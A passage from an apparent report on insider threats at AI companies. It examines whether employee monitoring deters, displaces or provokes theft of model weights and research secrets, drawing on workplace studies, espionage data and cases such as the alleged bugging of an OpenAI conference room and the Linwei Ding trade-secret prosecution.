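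A company may be able, at least in principle, to watch every route that can carry large amounts of data. If it does, a thief who gives up on one route will face similar risks on the others. But the thief's motive may be strong and lasting, because the gain is large enough to justify extensive preparation. The thief may also look for a colleague with broader access, so limiting who has that access makes displacement harder too.

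A research secret, such as the fact that a certain training method works or that an expensive approach failed, may fit in one sentence. Someone who attended the meeting can remember it, and someone who didn't may overhear it or ask a friend. No file needs to move, so a system that records file transfers would not detect the leak. An employee who already knows the secret can switch from copying documents to relying on memory with almost no effort.

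A researcher may remember the main idea and a few important numbers, but not a large body of code or the results of a thousand experiments. Monitoring document downloads can therefore reduce how much information leaves, even when it cannot stop the most important idea from getting out. But the company shouldn't assume that research secrets are as well protected as the weights.

Stronger protection for model weights might also push thieves towards training secrets. The extent of this shift depends on what the buyer wants. A competing laboratory with plenty of computing power could use the secrets to improve its own models, and might not mind much whether it got those or the weights. A criminal group that wanted to run a powerful model without restrictions could do little with a description of how to train one, so effective monitoring of the weights would prevent the theft rather than redirect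 it to secrets.

A company could prepare for displacement by identifying in advance the channels thieves might switch to and including them in its staged thefts. These tests would not show how many employees had switched, and there may be no good way to count those who switched to passing on secrets in conversation.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, where people often discussed confidential research, product plans and strategy. He had no authority to attend those meetings. The charge is using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He has not been tried, and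 the law presumes him innocent.

OpenAI monitored some channels but not others. *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company had cameras elsewhere in its offices but none in the conference room when the device was placed there. The company also had records of questions staff asked an internal AI assistant. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that these allegedly include the engineer's questions about meeting rooms, asked about six weeks earlier. OpenAI had not answered a question about whether those messages had alerted it before staff discovered the device.

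If the allegations are true, the office cameras did not deter him, but they helped investigators afterwards. The footage allegedly shows him near the room on several days, and a camera the company added after the discovery allegedly filmed him inside. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. Investigators had not established whether the device captured any conversation.

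The purpose of the recording is also in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays reporting by CNBC, quotes a defence motion stating that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume their investigation was complete. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that at a hearing on 24 November the judge said, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now", and allowed his release on a $1 million bond. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that prosecutors were asking a judge on 3 December to return him to custody because they believe his ties to Saudi Arabia give him a reason to flee.

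The case does not establish that OpenAI's monitoring of its files displaced the misconduct to a room without a camera. Someone who wanted to know what executives were discussing would have had reason to choose that room even without file monitoring, because the conversations took place there. The lack of a camera may have made the room more attractive, or may have played no part, since many meeting rooms have none. Similarly, if no weights were stolen, as appears to be the case, monitoring could have deterred the theft, or the person could have lacked suitable access or never wanted them.

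Showing displacement would require evidence of what the person would have done without file monitoring, such as an abandoned attempt to copy files followed by a turn to eavesdropping. Stronger evidence would come from introducing file monitoring at different times across many similar offices and searching for eavesdropping equally thoroughly in all of them. The public accounts of this case describe no abandoned attempt, and the case involves only one office, so there is no comparison group.

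## When monitoring increases misconduct

An employee who switches from a watched channel to an unwatched one already had a reason to steal. Monitoring might also lead people to break rules they would otherwise have kept, which critics of workplace surveillance call backfire.

### The backfire argument

Many employees don't steal even when they could easily get away with it. In Belot and Schröder's coin-sorting experiment, about 90% of the students took nothing, although nobody was watching for theft. Much of this honesty presumably comes from people's belief that stealing is wrong or their feeling that they owe their employer something.

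The argument that monitoring increases misconduct assumes that some employees take monitoring as a sign of distrust, while others conclude that preventing misconduct is now the job of whoever is watching. If either belief weakens the standards that kept them honest, little restrains them except the fear of being caught. Where detection is unlikely, that fear is weak and misconduct rises.

A small addition to Becker's model shows when this would happen. Suppose an employee who is indifferent to risk steals if

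G > p·f + m

where G is the gain from the theft, p is the probability of punishment, f is the cost of the punishment, and m is a moral cost, the smallest gain that would tempt the employee if there were no risk at all. Monitoring raises p but may lower m. Say that punishment costs 1,000 and that monitoring raises p from 1% to 5% in the channel it covers, but lowers m from 70 to 40 everywhere.

| | Before monitoring | After, watched channel | After, unwatched channel |
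|---|---|---|---|
| Expected punishment | 10 | 50 | 10 |
| Moral cost | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 90 | 50 |

Before monitoring, a theft worth 60 did not tempt this employee. It still doesn't in the watched channel, but it is now worthwhile in the unwatched one. Because the employee was honest before, the monitoring has added a theft rather than displaced one. Monitoring could also lead to theft in the channel it covers. If nobody reads the recordings and p rises only to 1.5%, the total there is 55, which is too low to deter a theft worth 60.

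### Agency, retaliation and crowding out

*Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023) argues that monitoring reduces employees' sense of agency, the feeling that they control their own choices. People who lose that feeling hold themselves less responsible for what they do. A warehouse worker under constant surveillance might come to see preventing theft as the security team's job, and feel little guilt about taking something the cameras missed.

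Retaliation is more deliberate. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, describe employees who see monitoring as a breach of their relationship with the employer and mistreat the employer to restore the balance. An angry employee may enjoy doing harm, which would make m negative.

Crowding out happens when an external reason for good behaviour replaces a person's own, and it can happen without anger or a feeling of injustice. Someone who used to record expenses accurately out of pride may start doing it because an auditor checks, and stop caring about whatever the auditor doesn't check.

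Different evidence would support each explanation. If employees are retaliating, their misconduct should target the employer and should decline if the employer explains itself or makes amends. If they have lost a sense of agency, they could also cheat customers or colleagues who have done nothing to them. If monitoring crowds out their own motives, their conduct should be worse after monitoring ends than it was before monitoring began. Hand washing in hospitals followed this last pattern, though crowding out is not the only possible explanation.

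### Do people cheat more when they know about monitoring?

Thiel and colleagues first surveyed about 100 American employees, some of whom were monitored at work. *Monitoring your employees at work may actually make them slack off* (Mellor, 2022) reports that the monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, disregard instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey could not show whether monitoring had caused the misconduct.

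In an experiment, researchers gave 200 employees a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance. Jean (2022), in *Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires*, reports that those told about the surveillance were more likely to cheat. The researchers concluded that monitoring makes employees feel less responsible for their own conduct.

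In BRINK News' *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, Thiel says that the harmful effect was weaker in organisations that generally treated their staff well. Employees who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of agency when their employer introduced monitoring. Retaliation by monitored employees would produce the same pattern, so this finding does not show which mechanism was at work. Thiel also says that introducing monitoring tends to make a workplace seem less fair. An employer with a good reputation among its staff may therefore lose some of that reputation by installing the software.

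The researchers decided who would hear about the surveillance, so the experiment is good evidence that monitoring can increase cheating, but it is poor evidence about whether this effect outweighs deterrence at work. Someone who cheats on a research task does not risk their career, so f is small, and even a slight fall in m could increase cheating.

How supervisors use the data may matter too. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two further studies in which employees performed worse and broke more rules when supervisors used monitoring to control them.

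### Control and distrust in economic experiments

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested whether people resent being controlled when money is at stake. One participant, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to give to another, the principal, who received two points for each one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could set a minimum or leave the choice free.

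Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. With a minimum of 10 points, agents gave 17.5 on average, compared with 23 when they were free to choose any amount. Purely selfish agents would have given exactly the minimum when controlled and nothing when free, so imposing a minimum would always have benefited the principal. Most of those who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

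Later results were weaker. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times in *Hidden Costs of Control* and mostly found negative effects too small to make control ineffective. A minimum also differs from monitoring because it leaves nothing to detect, and an agent who gives fewer points is being less generous without breaking a rule.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Does Monitoring Decrease Work Effort?* (2008), David Dickinson and Marie Claire Villeval varied how much principals monitored agents. Most agents worked harder when they were monitored more, as deterrence theory predicts. But there was also some evidence that monitoring above a certain level crowded out agents' own motivation. Crowding out depended on the personal link between agent and principal, and on whether the agent cared how they shared the proceeds. It may therefore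 be more likely in a small team whose members know their manager than in a large company where staff never meet the people who read the logs.

### Theft after pay cuts

The best field evidence that unfair treatment leads to theft comes from a study of pay, Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990), which followed three plants of a manufacturing company. Two plants cut pay by 15% for ten weeks. Management explained the reasons thoroughly and expressed regret at one of them, but gave only a short, uninformative announcement at the other. Pay at the third plant did not change.

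Greenberg estimated theft from inventory losses. Theft rose at both plants that cut pay, but much more at the one that explained the cut poorly, and it fell again after pay returned to normal. Each condition had only one plant, so some local difference could have affected the comparison. But a permanent difference between the plants would not explain why theft rose and fell with the pay cut.

A pay cut is a bigger grievance than a new logging system and also gives people a financial reason to steal. The comparison between the two plants that received different explanations is more relevant to monitoring, because employees at both lost the same share of their pay. If a respectful explanation can reduce theft after a pay cut, it might also reduce resentment of monitoring, although Greenberg did not test that.

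### Averages across studies

Two research groups have pooled studies of electronic monitoring. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people, and Siegel and colleagues combined 70 samples. The table gives the average correlations with monitoring and their 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
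|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Counterproductive behaviour | Not included | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Both analyses link monitoring to more stress, and neither shows a clear benefit for overall performance. In 2022, Ravid's group published an enlarged version with 94 samples and reached the same conclusions.

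Counterproductive behaviour is voluntary conduct that violates an organisation's norms, from slacking off to theft. Its correlation with monitoring is small, at 0.09, and is based on 11 samples. If an employer monitored half of its staff, a correlation of that size would put 54.5% of monitored employees in the half with more misconduct, compared with 45.5% of unmonitored employees.

The correlation between monitoring and misconduct also varies widely between workplaces. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.16. If they follow a normal distribution, most lie between −0.22 and 0.40, and monitoring goes with less misconduct in about 29% of settings. An employer therefore can't infer from the average that its own monitoring will increase misconduct.

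The purpose of monitoring may explain part of the variation. Ravid and colleagues grouped loss prevention with performance appraisal and found that monitoring of this kind correlated at −0.20 with employees' attitudes. Siegel and colleagues found no clear differences between purposes. Siegel, König and Jörg's *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (2025) surveyed blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations. More monitoring was associated with more stress, and neither the perceived purpose nor employees' participation in decisions measurably changed that.

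Feedback matters for deterrence because employees who never hear from a reviewer may stop believing that one exists. But in the analysis by Siegel and colleagues, monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave employees feedback and −0.02 when it did not. All the studies without feedback took place in laboratories, and all but one of those with feedback took place in real workplaces, so the difference may be due to the setting. The feedback was also mostly about how well people worked, and a note saying that a reviewer found nothing wrong with a session might be less stressful.

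### Objections to the backfire evidence

Monitoring and misconduct could be correlated because employers install monitoring where they already have a problem. Boston University's *I spy with my camera eye* describes such a case. In 2009 the US Transportation Security Administration received more than 7,000 complaints about belongings that vanished during airport screening, and it responded by installing closed-circuit cameras. If the airports with the most theft got the most cameras, a survey could find more theft where there were more cameras, even if every camera had reduced it.

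Monitoring and evasion may also increase each other. Michel Anteby, who studied the airport screeners with Curtis Chan, found that some of them tried to stay out of view, and that managers took this as a reason for more surveillance.

This objection applies to most of the evidence behind the correlation of 0.09. Only one of the studies of counterproductive behaviour took place in a laboratory, and field studies rarely assign monitoring at random. All the studies of counterproductive behaviour measured misconduct by asking employees or their co-workers. Where the same employees also reported how much they were monitored, resentment could have inflated the correlation, since a resentful person may notice more cameras and admit to more misconduct.

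The objection does not apply to the experiment by Thiel and colleagues, but the cheating in it was petty. People might cheat a little on a task because surveillance annoys them, yet never consider a serious theft. The students who sorted coins had the opportunity for both minor misconduct and theft. Those whose accuracy the researchers checked arrived later than the others but stole no more.

Field studies that measured theft directly mostly found that it fell under monitoring. Detectable theft fell in the restaurants that adopted monitoring software, and missing money fell in the Indonesian villages that expected an audit. The call-centre experiment by Nagin and colleagues is an even more direct test of whether monitoring increases misconduct, because the employer made checks seem rarer. False pledges increased, whereas they should have declined if monitoring had been weakening callers'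 honesty more than it deterred them.

### How both findings can be true

The two groups of studies mostly measure different conduct. The restaurant software recorded the thefts it was designed to catch, and managers learned who was responsible. Studies of counterproductive behaviour measure everything from long breaks to sabotage, much of which the monitoring does not cover. In the model, p rises a lot for the monitored thefts and hardly at all for other misconduct, while m may fall for both. An employer could then see less theft at the till but more slacking off in the stockroom.

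*Discipline Employees for Wasting Time Online?* (University of Alabama, 2024) describes a field study at a Portuguese software company that fits this account. After the company began monitoring internet use, personal browsing fell, but only temporarily. Employees also became less willing to help the company beyond what their jobs required. Withholding extra help breaks no rule, so this is a drawback of monitoring but not an increase in misconduct.

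A company could test this account properly by introducing monitoring to randomly chosen teams and measuring both watched and unwatched conduct with a method independent of the monitoring. The coin-sorting experiment came close, but its workers were students doing a temporary job. Until someone runs such a test in an ordinary workplace, the evidence better supports deterrence for conduct that an employer watches and punishes, and an increase in misconduct is most plausible for minor rules that nobody enforces.

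Even if monitoring backfires at an AI company, it seems unlikely to lead to the theft of model weights. Most researchers presumably object strongly to selling the weights, and irritation at new logging software would weaken that objection only a little. But the irritation might make them careless about locking a laptop or closing a checkpoint they no longer need. It could also affect how they respond to other people's misconduct. Research described by the University of East Anglia links controls that employees see as restrictive and punitive with absenteeism, reduced effort and turning a blind eye. If colleagues ignore odd behaviour, a thief becomes harder to catch, even if the monitoring hasn't tempted anyone to steal.

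Common advice on how to keep monitoring from backfiring conflicts with deterrence. Thiel recommends assuring employees that the employer won't use the data to punish them, and Tomczak (2017) recommends monitoring for learning and development "rather than deterrence". A company that wants to deter theft can't promise not to punish thieves. It could promise to use its records of checkpoint access only for security, not to compare how hard people work. It can also explain what it records and why. Mellor cites a study in which such an explanation raised employees' acceptance of monitoring by about 70%, though employees who accept monitoring may still misbehave.

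### Organisational support

The CERT Division, a cybersecurity group at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that employers should combine monitoring and sanctions with organisational support. Employees feel supported when they believe the organisation values their work, treats them fairly and cares about their well-being. Employers can encourage this by making promotion decisions transparent, giving staff a credible way to raise grievances, and helping those in personal difficulty.

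CERT's interest in support grew partly out of its work on sabotage. *Insider Threat Study* (2005), which it produced with the US Secret Service, examined 49 cases in which insiders had damaged their organisations' computer systems or data. Most of the insiders had a grievance, and a negative event at work, such as a dismissal or dispute, triggered most of the attacks. CERT researchers later described a vicious circle in which a disgruntled employee breaks minor rules, the employer imposes sanctions, and the sanctions make the employee more disgruntled.

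In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Andrew Moore and colleagues at CERT tested the value of support by analysing past incidents and surveying organisations that were concerned about insider threats. Organisations with more supportive practices tended to report less insider misconduct. Moore and colleagues recommend support in addition to monitoring and sanctions.

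This evidence is preliminary. The survey was small, and an organisation whose staff rarely misbehave may find it easier to treat them well. The sabotage cases had no comparison group, so we don't know how many employees with similar grievances did nothing. Greenberg's plants are better evidence that treatment affects theft, because the treatment changed before the theft did. But support addresses only some motives. It could stop a resentful engineer from taking revenge, but one who likes the company might still accept a large enough offer for its model weights.

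## Which insiders can be deterred

When a call-centre employer made its checks seem rarer, some workers invented more pledges and others carried on as before. These workers differed in deterrability, the degree to which a person's choice responds to the expected punishment. One classification has three groups. Acute conformists would obey a rule even if nobody enforced it. Deterrable people would break it if punishment seemed unlikely or mild enough, and incorrigible people break it whatever the threat. *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types* (Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr, 2018) classified 428 convicted felons separately for drunk driving, assault and robbery to see whether a person falls into the same group for all three offences.

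In the model from the previous section, an employee steals if the gain minus the moral cost, G − m, is greater than the expected punishment, p·f. Suppose f is 1,000 and a company punishes half of all thieves, so the expected punishment is 500. An employee for whom G − m is −50 would not steal even without monitoring. Monitoring deters an employee for whom it is 300, but not one for whom it is 800. If the company raises the chance of punishment to 90%, the expected punishment becomes 900, which deters the third employee too. An employee whom one company fails to deter may therefore be deterred at another that punishes a larger share of thieves.

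The threat of punishment also matters more to people who have more to lose and who think further ahead, and it doesn't matter at all to anyone whom the employer and the courts can no longer reach.

### Opportunists

An opportunist doesn't plan to steal but takes something when it is easy and looks safe, like a waiter who pockets the price of a drink. The gain is usually small compared with the value of the job. If a theft is worth $200 and dismissal would cost the employee $50,000, the expected loss exceeds the gain whenever the chance of dismissal is above 0.4%. Opportunists also expect to stay in their jobs, so the employer can carry out the threat of dismissal.

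On these grounds, opportunists should be the easiest insiders to deter, and most of the successful field studies involved opportunistic misconduct. But opportunists often don't look far ahead, and when an opportunity comes up they may not think of a risk they have never seen lead to consequences.

Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, in some ways resembled an opportunist more than a spy. His job gave him access to classified networks that warn users they are monitored, yet he shared top-secret intelligence with a Discord group, where the most he could expect to gain was probably attention. The Air Force inspector general found that people in his unit knew he was seeking out intelligence and failed to take proper action, but found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the leaks (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The inspector general also concluded that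 several officials had intentionally failed to take required action on his suspicious behaviour, and the Air Force disciplined 15 people (WBUR, 2023).

A court later sentenced Teixeira to 15 years in prison, so the available punishment was severe. The network's warnings did not deter him, but something else might have, because he may have learned from his colleagues' weak response that the risk was low. Nobody can tell from this one case whether a quick and serious response to his first searches would have stopped him.

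### Employees leaving for a competitor

In a book chapter on InformIT, researchers at CERT report that very few insiders stole intellectual property to sell it, although the researchers had expected money to be the motive. Most wanted it for a new job, for their own competing business, or for a foreign government or organisation. Someone who hopes to build a career on stolen files is thinking years ahead and has a reputation to lose, so this type should be fairly easy to deter.

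The threat of dismissal deters employees less as their leaving date approaches, because dismissal costs them only the pay they would have earned before leaving. This is an example of the last-period problem in economics. People in a continuing relationship behave well partly to keep it going, and they lose that reason when it is about to end.

Suppose an employee earns $20,000 a month and cannot start the next job early. The company has a 50% chance of detecting a theft, and if it does, it dismisses the employee one month after the theft.

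| Time left in the job | Pay lost through dismissal | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $220,000 | $110,000 |
| 6 months | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 months | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 weeks | $0 | $0 |

An employee who is leaving for a new job in two weeks has no reason to fear dismissal, even if detection is certain, because the company will find out too late. The company can still sue or call the police, and the new employer may withdraw its offer. These threats may also weaken if the employee moves abroad, depending on whether courts there cooperate.

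Employees who plan to leave know it before the company does, so extra scrutiny that begins with the resignation may miss earlier theft. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) recommends keeping logs long enough for reviewers to look back over the weeks before the resignation.

Their advice is based on CERT's case files. Of 48 insiders who stole intellectual property, more than half took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. Moore and colleagues also selected 26 cases with exact dates and counted the days between each thief's last theft and departure. They fitted a curve to these figures and used it to simulate 1,000 data sets. In the simulations, an average of about 70% of last thefts fell within the final 60 days of employment, and slightly more than 30% within the final three weeks.

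The percentages are rough, since there were few cases and the curve fitted them poorly. The selection of cases is a bigger problem for judging whether leaving makes people steal. All 26 thieves left before anyone discovered the theft, so the study cannot compare people who leave with people who stay. Counting from the last theft can also exaggerate the importance of departure, because someone who stole every week for five years would still have stolen something within a week of leaving.

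Even if theft increases before departure, the last-period problem may not be the only cause. An employee leaving for a new job can use the files there, so stealing them becomes more valuable just as the threat of dismissal fades.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took most of the risk well before he left. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the trial evidence. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential AI material from Google's network to a personal account. While still employed there, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the material to his personal computer. If Google had reviewed only his last 60 days of network activity,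 it would have missed the original copying, which ended months earlier.

Resigning did not protect Ding from prosecution. The authorities arrested him in March 2024, and a jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that in August the judge upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage counts. The evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, according to Business Today (2026). He therefore belongs with the employees who leave to compete rather than with the agents of a state. His lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's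 Intent* (2026).

In September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. The US Department of Justice describes another engineer who received 46 months after pleading guilty to a single count over technology for detecting missile launches. An employee can hardly predict the punishment from such different sentences, and anyone who knows only about Ding's might expect a short one.

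### What motivates spies

Grievance, conviction and recruitment by a state are easier to study in espionage cases, where investigators and journalists often look closely at motives. Herbig (2017) analysed 209 Americans in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, a report for PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre. The 209 include leakers and people who broke export controls as well as traditional spies. The table counts people by their only or main motive and by the period when they began.

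| Main motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Grievance | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Pleasing someone else | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

In the latest period, loyalty was almost as common a main motive as money. But many people had several motives, and money was one of them for 37 of the 67. Of the 50 whose payments are known, 34 were paid nothing.

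Herbig had to infer these motives from public sources, and spies tend to describe their intentions favorably after they are caught. For example, a spy who claims to have wanted to help a foreign country may also have wanted its money.

### Aggrieved employees

An aggrieved employee can get satisfaction from harming the employer even if the stolen files are useless to them. Grievance was the main motive for 27 of the 209 people in Herbig's study but played some part for 59, so it is more often one of several motives than the only one.

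During a dispute, such employees have something to lose by being dismissed while they still hope for a promotion or an apology. Once the company has dismissed them, the threat of dismissal no longer deters them, and anger may keep them from thinking about a prosecution that is months away.

An employer has its best chance of deterring disgruntled employees early, when organisational support could still remove their grievance too. A more severe threat could make the grievance worse. After a dismissal, revoking access is more reliable than any threat because it works however angry the person is.

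### People acting on conviction

Some insiders take secrets because they believe it serves a country or a cause. They may want no payment and may accept the risk for many years. Walter Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for three decades without taking money. People who report wrongdoing through lawful channels are a different group.

Punishment may also come too late to matter much. Herbig describes Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, who passed about 150 documents to an Israeli official between 1979 and 1985 because he wanted to help Israel. The FBI arrested him in 2008, 18 years after he retired. He replied "No problem" when a judge fined him $50,000 with no prison sentence.

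Most insiders who act out of strong conviction hide what they are doing, as the Myerses did, which suggests that they care about being caught. But hiding is weak evidence that they fear punishment, because being caught would also end their work for the cause.

For this type, the chance of failure may matter more than the punishment. Suppose an employee values success at the equivalent of $10 million, and punishment would cost them $3 million. A 90% chance of punishment has an expected cost of $2.7 million, so the employee goes ahead. If the company also stops 90% of transfers before the files get out, the expected gain falls to $1 million and the attempt is no longer worthwhile. An employee who gives up for this reason is not deterred in the strict sense, since fear of punishment alone was not enough.

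### Agents of a foreign state

A state can pay an insider, or have someone befriend or threaten them. Of the Americans in Herbig's study who began spying in 1990 or later, 60% volunteered. Foreign intelligence services recruited about a quarter, and friends or family recruited the rest.

Recruiters can weaken deterrence by making the risk seem smaller. Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon, gave information to a friend, Tai Shen Kuo, who paid for trips to Las Vegas and promised him a share in a future business. A hidden camera recorded Bergersen worrying that he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a classified report. Kuo assured him that he would only take notes from it. Bergersen handed over the report and was later sentenced to 57 months in prison. He believed the information was going to Taiwan, when Kuo was sending it to China, so Kuo had probably also made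 sharing it seem less wrong.

He had a career and his freedom to lose, and he was planning for his retirement, so he seems like someone a threat could have stopped. The meetings were being watched, and he might have been deterred if he had believed that.

A foreign state may also be able to shield an agent from punishment. Herbig counts eight people who began spying before 1990 and avoided trial by defecting to the country they had spied for. An agent who expects to live safely abroad has much less reason to fear prosecution in the United States.

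Coerced insiders are harder to deter. They may gain only relief from the threat, but they weigh their employer's punishment against what the state might do to them or their family. An employee who believes that refusing would put a parent in prison may see dismissal as minor. A safe way to report the threat would probably help more than a harsher punishment, which could discourage the employee from coming forward.

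Coercion was the main motive for five of the 68 people who began spying before 1980 and for none of the 141 who began later. Herbig attributes this partly to the fall of the Berlin Wall, which made it much harder for Communist governments in Eastern Europe to threaten the relatives of people in the West. She also argues that growing acceptance of homosexuality made a common form of blackmail less effective. These reasons may not apply to AI companies today. The study includes only US citizens, but the companies also employ foreign nationals, whose governments may have more power over their families.

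### Who is missing from the files

Case files leave out everyone whom monitoring deterred, and CERT's files also leave out thieves whose cases never reached a US court.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Employees who would steal without monitoring | 100 | 10 |
| Employees whom monitoring deters | 90 | 0 |
| Employees who steal | 10 | 10 |
| Thieves whom the company catches | 5 | 5 |

Each company ends up with five files, although monitoring deters 90% of would-be thieves at the first and none at the second.

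The same problem affects comparisons between types. Suppose 80 opportunists and 20 people with strong beliefs would steal without monitoring. Monitoring deters 90% of the opportunists but only 10% of the others, and the company catches half of those who still steal. Its files will contain four opportunists and nine people who acted on their beliefs. Most of the remaining thieves do act on their beliefs, but an employer who concluded from the files that opportunists were rare, and stopped monitoring, would soon have many more thefts.

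Even for the remaining thieves, the known cases are representative only if the company catches each type equally well. CERT had no case in which a system administrator stole intellectual property, which could mean that administrators are unusually honest or that they are unusually hard to catch. Herbig likewise accepts that there are undoubtedly undiscovered American spies.

Some case files also do not establish a motive, as with the engineer accused of hiding a recorder at OpenAI. To measure how easily each type of insider can be deterred, researchers would need to study people who considered stealing and decided against it, but those people have little reason to tell anyone.

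## Over-deterrence of whistleblowing and ordinary research

Case files also leave out people whom monitoring discouraged from doing something useful, such as a researcher who needed to open a checkpoint but worried about how it would look. This is over-deterrence, in which monitoring discourages lawful or useful conduct along with misconduct. Unlike backfire, it can affect a loyal workforce that breaks no rules.

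### How monitoring discourages innocent conduct

A log shows what someone did but seldom why. A researcher who copies a checkpoint to test a fix may type the same command as a thief who copies it to sell. A company that becomes more likely to investigate the thief usually becomes more likely to investigate the researcher too. Other researchers may hold back because they aren't sure what the rules allow.

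Suppose copying a checkpoint would let a researcher fix a fault a day sooner. The company would gain $5,000, but the researcher would gain only the equivalent of $100 in saved effort and credit. There is a 0.5% chance that a reviewer will mistake the copy for attempted theft, and an accusation would cost the researcher the equivalent of $50,000 in stress and lost reputation. The expected cost is $250, so the researcher waits, and the company misses out on the $5,000 without knowing it. If the chance were 0.1%, the expected cost would be $50 and the researcher would make the copy.

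Because theft of weights is so rare, almost all alarms will concern innocent people. If 1,000 researchers open checkpoints a total of 100,000 times a year for proper reasons, and software flags one in 1,000 of these, it will produce 100 false alarms a year, or one for every ten researchers. A polite question takes the person a few minutes to answer and shows that somebody is checking. If the security team instead starts by suspending the researcher's access, colleagues will soon learn to avoid anything that might set off an alarm.

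### Wikipedia and the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), that revealed widespread internet surveillance. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people then read less about sensitive subjects on Wikipedia. (Legal scholars call over-deterrence of speech or reading a chilling effect.) He studied 48 articles on topics related to terrorism, which according to The Washington Times (2016) included "car bomb", "jihad" and "Taliban".

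Penney used an interrupted time series, which compares the level and trend of a series before and after an event. Views fell immediately after June 2013, and the long-term trend also changed. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, reports a fall of nearly 30%. Views fell more for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive.

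Reading an encyclopedia article about car bombs is legal, and presumably almost none of these readers were planning an attack. If the disclosures caused the fall in readership, people gave up innocent reading even though their actual risk of punishment was close to zero.

Scholars have long doubted that anyone can prove a chilling effect. Penney quotes Frederick Schauer, an early theorist of the idea, who conceded in 1978 that its assumptions about behaviour were "most likely unprovable". The legal scholar Daniel Solove pointed out that the main evidence is often people's own word that they held back, and that accepting it would let anyone prove a chilling effect. Page views avoid this reliance on people's own accounts because they record what people did.

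These findings don't show why people read the articles less, though. The disclosures reached everyone at once, so their effect is hard to separate from that of other events. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, may have drawn readers to articles about terrorism who then lost interest by the summer. Readership fell more for sensitive topics, which is evidence against a general loss of interest, but those may also be the topics that the news had made popular. Some readers may have looked elsewhere, in which case the fall on Wikipedia overstates how many people stopped reading about these subjects.

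The 30% figure from Wikipedia would be a poor forecast for an AI company. Employees have more to fear than Wikipedia's readers did, because their employer can identify them by name and dismiss them. But they also have more reason to keep reading files, because they need them to do their jobs.

### The factory curtain

The best workplace evidence comes from a mobile phone factory in southern China with 14,000 employees. For *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), three Chinese-born students worked on the assembly lines without telling their colleagues they were researchers. Managers could see the whole floor and wanted workers to suggest improvements, but the suggestion boxes were empty. Workers had plenty of faster methods, which they used only when no manager was near.

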